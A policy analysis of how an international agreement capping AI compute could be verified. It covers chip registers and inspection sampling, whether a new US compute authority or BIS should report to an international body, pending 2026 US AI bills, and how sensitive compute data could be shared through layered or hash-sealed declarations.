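Baker and colleagues would also expect a host government to detect violations on its territory sooner than outsiders could, and to report them. If the government failed to report one, that could suggest it was involved. This rule would give a counterpart a strong reason to search properly, but it might make an incompetent agency look dishonest.

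### One site's books

Suppose a data centre opens the year with 100,000 chips, each worth one H100-equivalent. During the year it receives 12,000, ships 4,000 to another site and scraps 500. Its books should then show:

100,000 + 12,000 − 4,000 − 500 = 107,500

Staff count the chips and find 107,380, which leaves 120 unaccounted for.

That is about 0.1 percent of the stock. In a fuel plant, such a gap might fall within the measurement error, but chips can be counted exactly, so either somebody has made a mistake or chips have gone missing. A delivery may have arrived 15 servers short, with eight chips in each server. Staff may have returned faulty chips to the manufacturer without recording it, or overlooked a rack that was out for repair.

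The counterpart would compare the site's books with the supplier's invoices and with the records of the site that received the 4,000 chips. It would also ask for proof that the 500 scrapped chips had been destroyed. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, broken chips count as working ones until inspectors have certified their destruction, because somebody might repair them. If the site had thrown them away without that certification, its books would have to show 108,000 chips and the gap would grow to 620.

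The 120 missing chips are 7.5 times the draft's 16-chip cap on unmonitored clusters. An owner could split them into eight groups of 15, each under the cap, but the draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rule. If the chips ran together at half their peak speed, the authors' assumption, they would reach 10^22 operations in about a day and the forbidden 10^24 in about 97 days.

If an agreement covered only clusters of thousands of chips, as Baker and colleagues have in mind, the same gap would be a record-keeping problem. The accuracy a counterpart needs therefore depends heavily on where negotiators set the threshold.

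### How many chips inspectors must check

In that example the operator counted honestly and reported the gap. A dishonest operator would report 107,500 chips, including the missing ones. Inspectors could test the register by checking a random sample, as the IAEA does with national records.

Let N be the number of chips on the register, d the number that are missing and n the number that inspectors check. Any one missing chip escapes the sample with a probability of about 1 − n/N. All d of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^d. For a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, that probability has to fall to 0.05. Solving for n, with a small correction because inspectors do not check the same chip twice, gives:

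n ≈ (1 − 0.05^(1/d)) × (N − (d − 1)/2)

With N = 107,500, the results are:

| Chips missing | Chips to check | Share of the register |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 320 | 0.3% |
| 120 | about 2,650 | 2.5% |
| 100 | about 3,170 | 2.9% |
| 17 | about 17,400 | 16% |
| 1 | about 102,100 | 95% |

The number of checks needed is roughly three times N divided by d. The table includes a row for 17 missing chips because that is the smallest number that would break the draft's cap. If each check took five minutes, one inspector could rule out a loss of 1,000 chips in about 27 hours, but ruling out a loss of 17 would take about 1,450 hours, or 36 working weeks. Random checks therefore suit an agreement meant to detect losses of thousands of chips much better than one meant to detect losses of dozens.

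These figures assume, as nuclear sampling does, that the operator cannot predict which entries inspectors will pick and that inspectors can recognise a false one. With chips, inspectors would have to spot dummies, dead chips and copied serial numbers. Baker and colleagues suggest cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The figures also assume that no one brings in chips from another site to fill the gaps during the visit.

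The number of servers inspectors must check also depends on how the chips were removed. Suppose inspectors open whole servers and see all eight chips at once. If the operator took one chip from each of 120 servers, inspectors would need to open only about 330 of the site's roughly 13,400 servers. If it removed 15 complete servers and left them on the register, inspectors would need to check about 2,430 server entries. A careful operator would therefore remove whole servers, although an empty rack slot is quick to spot.

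### Where the comparison with uranium fails

An inspector who finds uranium still in its container knows it isn't in a bomb, but a chip can be used to break an agreement without leaving its rack. The same chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. At the example site, an inspector who worried only about the 120 missing chips would overlook the greater danger from the 107,380 that remain. If the remaining chips all worked on one training run at half their peak speed, they would pass 10^24 operations in about two and a half hours, while the missing chips would need 97 days.

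A counterpart would therefore need to record how chips are used as well as which chips are present. Baker and colleagues propose accounting for computing time much as nuclear accountants do for uranium. The operator declares each job, and verifiers rerun random pieces of it on computers they trust. Sensors on the chips' power supply help show whether the declared jobs explain all the work the chips did.

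This requires very high precision. The site has about 940 million chip-hours available a year, and a run of 10^24 operations needs about 280,000 of them, or 0.03 percent. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that readings from outside the chip are imprecise and best suited to agreements that can tolerate significant error. They aim to catch much bigger projects, and even 2,000 H100s working for two months would do about ten times as much computation as the forbidden run.

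Restricting what the chips can do may be more practical than accounting for every hour of their use. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' requests does, at least with the methods of 2025. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into sets of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each set and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. A counterpart would then inspect cables as well as chips, which is easier than reading code. The restriction would fail if developers found ways to train over slow connections.

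Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years. If they last four years, a site with 100,000 chips replaces 25,000 a year and records 25,000 arrivals and 25,000 departures. Even the busiest nuclear authority in the IAEA's survey used far fewer lines to report changes for a whole country, although one line can cover a batch. Newer chips are more powerful, so the register must also record each chip's type. If the 120 missing chips were a model three times as fast as the H100, they would equal 360 H100s, or 22.5 times the cap.

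The danger threshold also falls over time, whereas the amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap of 16 chips would have to drop to about 5 after one year and 2 after two years to give the same protection. Their draft restricts research into better algorithms largely for this reason. Without such restrictions, a counterpart would have to register people who owned less and less computing power, and eventually those with ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt anyone could or should monitor.

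Finally, the accounts would not include undeclared chips, just as nuclear accounts do not include undeclared uranium, and the chips are harder to find. Nuclear inspectors can look for radioactive traces, while an AI chip resembles other computer equipment and gives off nothing distinctive except heat. A hidden cluster of 120 H100s would draw about 84 kilowatts, far too little to stand out in a city. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

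They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A Chinese counterpart could not find those chips in its import records, and an American one might have listed them under the wrong country.

The rapid replacement of chips helps a little. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, untracked chips would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power each year. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, not their share. They are right about the early years of an agreement, when a hidden stock of older chips could still be used to train a forbidden model.

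## The argument for a dedicated compute authority

Several authors have proposed national AI regulators with some of the powers a compute counterpart would need, mostly for domestic reasons. Together they make most of the case for giving the job to a dedicated compute authority, though none of them argues it in full.

### Chip regulators and model regulators

A dedicated compute authority would start with hardware, running a chip registry of the kind Scher and Thiergart propose. To act as a counterpart, it would also need the power to enter data centres and punish owners who file false reports.

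Most of the AI regulators under discussion focus on models rather than compute. An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, usually with the developer's permission. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A licensing commission would go further and decide whether a company may train or release a model.

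An industry-run regulator would also test models, but companies would fund the testing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one based on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. Companies would submit models up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first. Nguyen and colleagues warn that allied governments will be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards. Rival governments would presumably be even more reluctant.

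Suppose a company owns 50,000 AI chips, rents them out and has never trained a model. Inspectors checking a compute agreement would probably want to visit its data centres in the first year. But a safety institute would have no model to test, a licensing commission would receive no application from the company, and an industry body for model developers might not count it as a member.

One agency could of course regulate both chips and models, and some of the proposals combine the two.

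### Four proposals and their domestic bodies

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, proposes the powers closest to those of a compute authority. Under its plan, the safety institutes would become independent national regulators that issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train a model with more than 10^25 operations, and companies that build on a licensed model would need another. Cloud providers and data centres would need a "compute licence" if they could perform more than 10^17 operations per second, which takes only about 100 H100 chips. They would also have to track their hardware and check their customers' identities.

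A data centre just below the compute threshold, running at half its peak speed, would need more than six years to reach 10^25 operations, so the compute licence would cover almost everyone who could break the training rule on a single site. But ControlAI does not mention foreign inspectors or reports to an international body, so its regulator would be a counterpart only if a later treaty made it one.

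In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted common standards and had a regulator able to enforce them, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national aviation authorities. Certified countries would refuse AI products from uncertified ones and could also refuse to sell them chips. Domestic regulators would be the organisation's counterparts, dealing with the companies and giving it information about how they regulated them.

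This division is partly meant to protect secrets, since foreign officials who never enter a leading AI company cannot take its methods. Under one version of the standards, each country would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. Licensed operators would have to account for every such chip they bought from manufacturers and report customers who were training frontier models.

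These accounts would give a national regulator much of what it needed for a chip register. However, the international organisation would mainly examine the regulator's work. The scheme makes hardware tracking optional and excludes military AI. A regulator under this scheme would have less to show foreigners than one that received IAEA-style inspectors.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only implies a role for a national compute regulator. Under the proposal, companies would notify their government before large training runs, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres used their chips. An International AI Agency would monitor these national systems and might eventually send its own auditors into data centres. Belfield leaves model testing largely to safety institutes but does not say which national body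 would receive the agency's auditors.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that has the same gap. Safety institutes would set a compute threshold and examine models above it, and governments would have to pause development if an institute found an unacceptable risk. Cloud providers would report their customers' compute use to "a designated authority", which the paper does not name. The paper suggests that an international institution might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

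A treaty that relied on safety institutes would also need one in every important country. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute. Researchers had identified five Chinese institutions that together did similar work, but inspectors would not have known which one to contact.

### Four premises

The case for a dedicated compute authority runs as follows:

1. An international verification body deals with states, so each state needs a domestic body with power over the private owners of chips.
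2. That body must cover chips that never leave the country.
3. It must be able to pass information to the international body.
4. The other parties must be able to believe it, which is hard if its mission is to deny them chips.

Even if all of this is true, most of the argument for setting up a new agency instead of using an export-control agency is about powers, and a legislature can give powers to an old agency as easily as to a new one. Only the point about belief depends on which agency holds them.

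### Power over private owners

Draft treaties make governments responsible for reporting. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) would require each state to report the amount and location of its large concentrations of advanced hardware. The reports would have to be good enough for others to check the declared sites and detect secret ones. In the United States, private companies own most of this hardware, so a foreign ministry could not complete the report unless some part of the government could make those companies supply the figures.

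An international body could instead deal with companies directly. Trager and colleagues would offer this as a service to countries that could not afford their own regulator. International staff would do the technical monitoring, and the home government would only have to impose penalties. Direct monitoring might also make the results more credible. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared nuclear inspections to a lift company's inspections, and doubted that people would trust a sign saying that "the owner of the house has inspected it".

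This is a good alternative for a country with a handful of data centres, which might need only a contact point, a law and a court. It is much less plausible for the United States or China. Trager and colleagues expect both countries to build capable regulators of their own. Neither government is likely to let foreign officials supervise its leading AI companies from day to day.

A government might also get the figures by asking companies for them. Belfield thinks a chip registry could begin with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. That would be a quick start, but it would work only while all six were willing, and it would miss any company that entered the market later. TSMC is Taiwanese, so even this short list needs the cooperation of more than one government.

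### Chips that stay at home

BIS has already tried to count chips sold at home, which normally need no export licence, and this is the best reason to doubt that the job requires a new authority. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have made American companies report their largest training runs and computing clusters every quarter, including those they planned for the next six months. The rule did not depend on any export taking place, because its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

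The proposed rule would have required companies to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations. They would also have had to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second if its machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

An export-control agency can therefore count chips at home if the law requires it to. But BIS set its threshold very high compared with the other proposals. The last column assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision.

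| Proposal | Smallest site or cluster covered | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | More than 16 H100-equivalents | 16 |
| ControlAI's compute licence | 10^17 operations per second | 100 |
| Data-centre licence in Trager and colleagues | More than 1,000 high-end chips | 1,000, depending on the chip |
| BIS's proposed rule of 2024 | 10^20 operations per second, with fast connections | 100,000 |

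With 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast, BIS's threshold would fall to about 50,000 chips. Even then, a company with 400,000 H100s at ten sites of 40,000 each, joined by slower links, would have had no cluster to report. The government would have learned who could train the very largest models, but it would not have had a national inventory.

A later rule could have lowered the threshold, but the greater weakness was that the reporting scheme depended on the president's support. BIS was carrying out Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked before BIS had issued a final rule, so the scheme never took effect. Another president could try again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Defense Production Act, which provided the power to demand the information.

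Treaty partners would want a register that a new president couldn't simply end, so they have good reason to ask for a statute. But that statute could put BIS in charge, so the need to cover domestic chips is a stronger argument for a new law than for a new agency.

### Information for an international body

Proposals differ widely in how much a counterpart must disclose. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires a full chip register, whereas Trager and colleagues would have states report mainly on their own regulation. Belfield favours remote checks in which an auditor sends a coded challenge to a randomly chosen chip and times the reply. A late reply suggests the chip is busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.

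A new authority's register would show where the country's largest AI sites were and how powerful each one was. That information would be just as sensitive whoever held it, and the security services would care about it. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar point about model testing. They argue that a body with early access to every leading company's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and that some of its findings would themselves be national-security assets.

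They recommend settling the levels of disclosure before the first classified finding arrives, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. The same advice applies to a chip register. A legislature that created a compute authority with a treaty in mind could specify in the founding statute what information may be shared abroad and in how much detail. Congress wrote the confidentiality rules for export controls for other purposes, and whether they would block such reports is a separate legal question. If they would, amending them might still be quicker than creating an agency.

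### An agency that denies chips

Under an agreement between the United States and China, Chinese officials would have to rely on a register kept by BIS, the agency that decides which chips China may buy. They might suspect BIS of leaving some American chips out. They would also worry that if the international body circulated any part of China's declarations, the Americans who choose the next targets for export restrictions could read it.

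This is the strongest part of the case for a separate authority, and changing BIS's legal powers would not address it. But BIS may know more than any other agency about where exported chips went. A domestic register covers only chips inside the country, so without BIS's records an inventory could miss chips smuggled into China.

Congress was arguing about chip diversion in the first week of December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers he had been unaware of any diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned whether he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia had shipped to Megaspeed, as he had said earlier in the year. To resolve such a dispute, a government would need investigators who could track chips abroad.

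A dedicated authority would therefore still depend on BIS's export-control records for part of its evidence. It could request those records and sign the declaration itself, as some nuclear safeguards authorities do with information from other ministries. Treaty partners would then deal with the dedicated authority instead of BIS.

Export controls may also be part of the agreement. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the international body would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. Scher and Thiergart describe a shared list of countries to which members would restrict exports. Export-control officials would enforce such a treaty, and if China had joined it, they would no longer have to keep ordinary AI chips from China.

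That weakens the objection to BIS but doesn't remove it. A treaty can change an agency's instructions quickly, but its staff would still be the people who had spent years trying to slow China down. A new authority would start without that history, although its government could still order it to falsify the register.

The case for a separate authority also depends on who joins the agreement. Belfield expects that an International AI Agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. Allies that can already buy the chips they want have less reason to see BIS as an adversary. The case is strongest for an agreement between the United States and China, which is also the hardest to reach.

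### Work before an agreement exists

A new authority might spend years compiling declarations that no foreign body had asked for. Companies would bear the cost of reporting, and good engineers would have little reason to stay in an agency that was waiting for a treaty.

Supporters can reply that nuclear accounts had domestic uses. American plants had to account for their nuclear material under national law long before 1980, when the country's voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect. These accounts help a government notice theft and trace losses, and the American regulator did not need foreign inspectors to act on the missing fuel rods at Millstone.

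A chip register could also have domestic uses. Belfield suggests that usage reports would help a government detect large training runs that nobody had declared, and that inspections would help show whether chips had been smuggled. Trager and colleagues propose that licensed data centres turn away unlicensed developers, and a regulator could check whether they did. The work need not be vast, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

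However, the nuclear comparison is weaker than it appears. A missing fuel rod can injure people whatever a country's policy on nuclear weapons, while a missing chip mostly affects its owner and insurer. A government needs a national chip register only if it has other rules that depend on compute or wants help enforcing export controls.

Congress would be easier to persuade if the authority's first job were to help with export controls, but that work could undermine its later role in international verification. If the authority spent its first years catching people who smuggled chips to China, Chinese negotiators would have little reason to prefer it to BIS. It would be a more credible counterpart if it began with domestic safety rules, but the United States would first have to adopt safety rules that depend on knowing where the chips are.

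### American proposals in late 2026

Congress has not passed a bill that would create a dedicated compute authority. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. The most relevant proposals since June concern frontier models and their developers.

The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft, is the broadest proposal. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's subjects as including rules for frontier models, workforce training, cybersecurity and international standards. Work on international standards could help negotiators agree on definitions, but it wouldn't create a duty to declare chips.

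Trahan's FRONTIER Act followed in July. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that every frontier developer would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The company in the earlier example, which rents out 50,000 chips and trains no models, would not be a frontier developer.

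Another bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents it as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. CAISI's findings about AI abilities could help negotiators decide when to slow down, but they would not show how many chips anyone owned.

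Hashim and colleagues describe three more ambitious bills that were under discussion by December 4: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, the only one with sponsors from both parties. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require a licence before a model's release, and SAFE would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

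Hashim and colleagues mention no chip register in any of the three, and no duty to report to an international body. SAFE comes closest to covering compute, because it would let CAISI make companies observe limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", and compute is an obvious input. To enforce a limit on compute, CAISI would have to find out how much each developer was using, and it might ask data centres for records. But its authority would begin with the developer, so it might not find out about chips that a company used for other purposes.

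The choice of department also matters because a new regulator in Commerce would answer to the same cabinet secretary as BIS. Congress could give the two bodies separate staff and files, but a foreign government might still see little difference between them, especially since SAFE would also let that secretary block a model's release.

A new regulator would also not be ready quickly. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, while the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows 120 days for the first chip register.

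## Which compute data are sensitive, and why

Compute data include both the national total of AI chips and the code of unreleased models. A government could publish the total with little harm, but a rival that obtained the code could save years of research. Before a state decides which agency should hold compute data, it needs to know what a rival could do with each kind and whether inspectors need it.

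### Seven kinds of data

Inspectors need chip counts most of all. Rivals already estimate national totals from chipmakers' sales, so they would learn fairly little from an official total. They would learn more from a count for one company. A company running 200,000 H100s at half their peak speed can complete a training run of 10^27 operations in about 116 days. A competitor who also knew when the chips arrived could estimate the earliest date for the company's next large model. A state might also want to hide a low count, because rivals may bargain harder once they know it is behind.

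Inspectors also need site locations. The largest data centres are hardly secret, because they appear in satellite photographs and planning applications. Smaller sites are easier to keep secret, and a complete list would give an enemy targets for sabotage or missile strikes. The list would stay useful for years because data centres are hard to move.

Inspectors need only some of the information about a site's layout and physical security. They can study the building plans at the site without taking copies. They do not need guards' schedules or details of the alarm systems and the operator's cybersecurity, all of which a spy could use to steal a model.

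A cloud provider's customer list is sensitive because it tells competitors whom to approach and could tell a foreign intelligence service which AI developer an attack on the provider would disrupt. Inspectors do not need the list to verify an agreement that only caps chips. If the agreement limits training runs, they need to know that no customer has split a forbidden run among several accounts. The provider could identify customers by code numbers, but someone would still have to check that no two numbers belonged to the same owner.

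A workload is what the chips are computing: the model, its training data and the code. Baker and colleagues single these out as the information verification most needs to protect, especially from theft. Inspectors may need to check a fact about a workload, such as whether a training run stayed under a limit, but they don't need to see the workload itself if they can check that fact by some trusted method.

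Military and intelligence computing is harder to deal with. A sudden rise in an intelligence agency's computing power might reveal a new programme. But if a state could leave any building off its declaration by calling it military, the declaration would be of little use for verification. Refusing inspectors access also shows which sites are sensitive. If they may enter 49 of a country's 50 large data centres, other states will know to watch the remaining one. A state could make its sensitive sites harder to identify by letting some ordinary commercial sites claim the same restrictions.

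Leads on smuggling include informants' names, suspicious invoices and lists of front companies. Disclosing them could endanger the informants and, during an investigation, would warn the suspects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026) describes one such investigation, in which Malaysia's trade ministry was checking whether chips imported by a company called Speedmatrix had later left the country lawfully. Inspectors do not need these leads to count chips in the United States, though they could use them to look for undeclared chips in China. A government that wants to help with that search can leave the leads out of its own declaration and pass them on separately, as member states sometimes do with the IAEA.

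Data also become more sensitive when combined. An address, a chip count and a customer's name may each be harmless, but together they can identify the building where a particular company is training its next model.

### What BIS collects

BIS collects compute data mainly when a company wants to export chips, and several rules since 2024 have added to the data it holds. It has no register of American data centres.

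The *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Takes on AI*, applicants had to describe their customers and their plans for cybersecurity and staff security, and then report twice a year. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that officials would check whether the data centres met their conditions, and that companies re-exporting chips had to give BIS the name and address of each approved recipient.

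BIS also gets data from chip factories. The Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) was meant to improve reporting on newer customers, who may be more likely to divert chips. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* describes quarterly reporting tied to chip designers whose applications for BIS approval are still pending.

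In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling some advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, and asked for more information in return. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applicants must list any remote users who are based in China, Russia or six other places, or whose parent companies are. An independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Applicants must also show that the computing power they export will not exceed half of what has gone to American customers for use in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. BIS therefore receives some evidence about domestic sales, but a sales total does not show which data centres have the chips.

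The latest rule covers rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that gap from 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows the site will provide a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

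The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", added up across linked data centres, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. BIS's abandoned 2024 proposal for domestic clusters would have applied from about 100,000 H100s.

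Data centres that already provide this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Their applications will presumably describe the sites, the customers and the amount of computing power. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as BIS receives reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Another exemption covers recommender systems, the software that chooses what online shoppers and social media users see, and EconoTimes notes that it also depends on reporting.

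Other departments would probably want a say in what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told inspectors. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule.

Most of these records show a chip's intended destination, which may not be its current location. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring exported chips to have a means of verifying their location and exporters to tell BIS if a chip turned up somewhere else. The November rule relies instead on licences, reports and customer checks.

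A foreign inspector in the United States would need a full list of American sites and chip counts, which BIS's files lack. The files do contain customers' names, security plans and leads on smuggling, but these mostly concern sites abroad and the inspector would not need them. If BIS became the counterpart, it would have to base most of its declaration on new data, and it could keep many of its existing files confidential.

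### The case against sharing

The strongest objection to sharing these data is that details of American computing power could reach the Chinese government, which BIS is trying to hold back. China is the main target of the November rule, and an agreement with China would probably put Chinese nationals among the inspectors or Chinese officials on the governing board. A leak would also be permanent, because a company cannot move a billion-dollar building or make a rival forget a training method.

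The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can read the declarations, even if each of them is trustworthy. Suppose there are 200 readers, and each has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the declarations in any year. The chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86 percent. With 20 readers, it is about 18 percent. These figures are only illustrative and treat each person's risk as independent, but they show how much a state gains by limiting the number of readers.

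The history of UN inspections in Iraq gives the objection more weight. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission many of its experts and gave it intelligence. Iraq hid much of its weapons work, including a biological programme that it admitted only in 1995. To find what was hidden, inspectors began intercepting the communications of Iraqi security services. The same services protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were also valuable to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

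In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission's work for its own spying. In March the Washington Post reported that American agents had also hidden listening equipment, without telling the commission, in the system that relayed pictures from its remote cameras. American officials acknowledged helping the inspectors but said the purpose was disarmament. Richard Butler, who led the commission, denied allowing anyone to use it for spying. Scott Ritter, an inspector who had resigned in August 1998, maintained that the United States had taken over the eavesdropping for its own ends.

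The inspectors had already withdrawn in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and Iraq never let the commission return. The Security Council replaced it a year later with a body whose staff worked for the UN rather than being on loan from governments, but inspections did not resume until November 2002. The spying reports were only part of the reason for this gap, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years.

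The dispute is an imperfect precedent for a leak of declared data, because the inspectors were intercepting communications that Iraq had never agreed to share. The United States was accused of misusing the inspections, and Chinese officials could cite this as a reason to keep American inspectors out of Chinese data centres. So both governments would want strict limits on the equipment inspectors bring in and on their dealings with intelligence services.

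### How the IAEA protects what it learns

The IAEA reduces the risk partly by limiting what it collects. Under its template for safeguards agreements, it may require only the minimum information it needs. It may not pass what it learns to other states, although its Board of Governors can receive specific information when the IAEA's work requires it. Among IAEA staff, only those who need the information for their safeguards duties may see it. The IAEA can publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree. The Additional Protocol adds a stricter system of protection, including confidentiality terms for staff and procedures for dealing with breaches. The Board approves and reviews this system.

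A state can also reject individual IAEA inspectors. Under an AI agreement with the same rule, the United States could reject every Chinese candidate, and China could reject every American one. The IAEA's Board can take up repeated refusals if they impede inspections. Two rivals could instead agree from the start to use inspectors from other countries, but both governments would still sit on the board that reads the results.

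These rules do not prevent every leak. The IAEA's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists within hours of going to member states. Far fewer people have access to the detailed plans of a nuclear plant, which probably protects the plans better than marking them confidential.

### The same data in a different agency

A dedicated compute authority would face the same objection, because its register would be just as useful to a spy. Civilian agencies can lose very sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal staffing, disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check information on 21.5 million people. A new agency might be easier to break into, because it would be hiring staff and building its computer systems at the same time.

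Supporters of a new authority can reply that it could collect less data. It can keep a chip register without knowing who rents the chips, whereas BIS needs to know about Chinese customers to enforce the November rule. The authority could also do without informants' reports. A hacker who broke in would get the register but no case files, and officials who met inspectors every day could not accidentally reveal information the authority had never collected.

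Separation might also encourage companies to report honestly. The November rule makes claims about whether earlier arrangements for serving Chinese customers were legal, and Morrison Foerster describes some of those claims as contestable. A company that tells BIS about such arrangements may be supplying evidence against itself. If the law stopped a separate authority from passing reports to BIS, companies would have less to fear, but the authority might have to withhold evidence of smuggling. Legislators could allow it to hand over evidence of serious crimes, but that would make some companies cautious again.

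BIS could get much of the same benefit by setting up a separate unit with its own staff and files, but foreign governments would find it hard to tell whether investigators elsewhere in BIS were reading those files. They could not be certain that two separate agencies kept their files apart either, though they could at least read the law that separated them.

### Layered declarations and totals

Either agency could divide its declaration into layers, so that each reader sees only what that reader needs. One possible division is:

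| Reader | What the reader sees |
|---|---|
| All member states | A rounded national total, and whether inspectors found any violation |
| A few analysts at the international body | The number and type of chips at each site, under a code name |
| Inspectors on a visit | The site's address, serial numbers and building plans, which stay on the premises |
| The national counterpart | The full chip register |
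| Domestic investigators | Customers' identities and leads on smuggling |

Military sites would need separate terms, perhaps a chip count and a short visit under managed access.

Totals are safer to share than itemised lists, but a reader can sometimes use them to work out the details. If a state reports that five companies own a million chips in total, and four of them publish their own figures, a reader can subtract to find the fifth company's figure. If the national total rises by 60,000 in a quarter when only one large data centre opened, a reader can estimate roughly how many chips that centre holds. Rounding totals to the nearest 100,000 and reporting them once a year would make both estimates less precise. However, outsiders cannot check a total unless they can trace it to actual sites.

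### Checks that reveal only one fact

A sealed declaration lets a state commit itself to a detailed list without handing it over. For each site, the counterpart writes an entry containing the address, the chip count and a long random number, then runs it through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The international body receives only the fingerprints, and nobody can feasibly work back from them to the entries. The random number prevents a rival from trying every plausible address and chip count until one matches. The counterpart cannot alter an entry later without changing its fingerprint.

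If the list has 500 sites, the international body might pick 20 fingerprints at random. The counterpart would reveal those entries, and inspectors would visit the sites. As with nuclear records, a sample of this size would probably include at least one false entry if one in ten were false. The other 480 addresses would stay secret. If a satellite photograph showed a suspicious building, the international body could also ask for its entry, and the state would have to produce one that matched a fingerprint or admit that it had not declared the site.

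Arms-control researchers have proposed similar sealed declarations for nuclear weapons. The main drawback of sealed declarations is that each round reveals more of the list. If each round revealed 20 more sites, the whole list would be open after 25 rounds.

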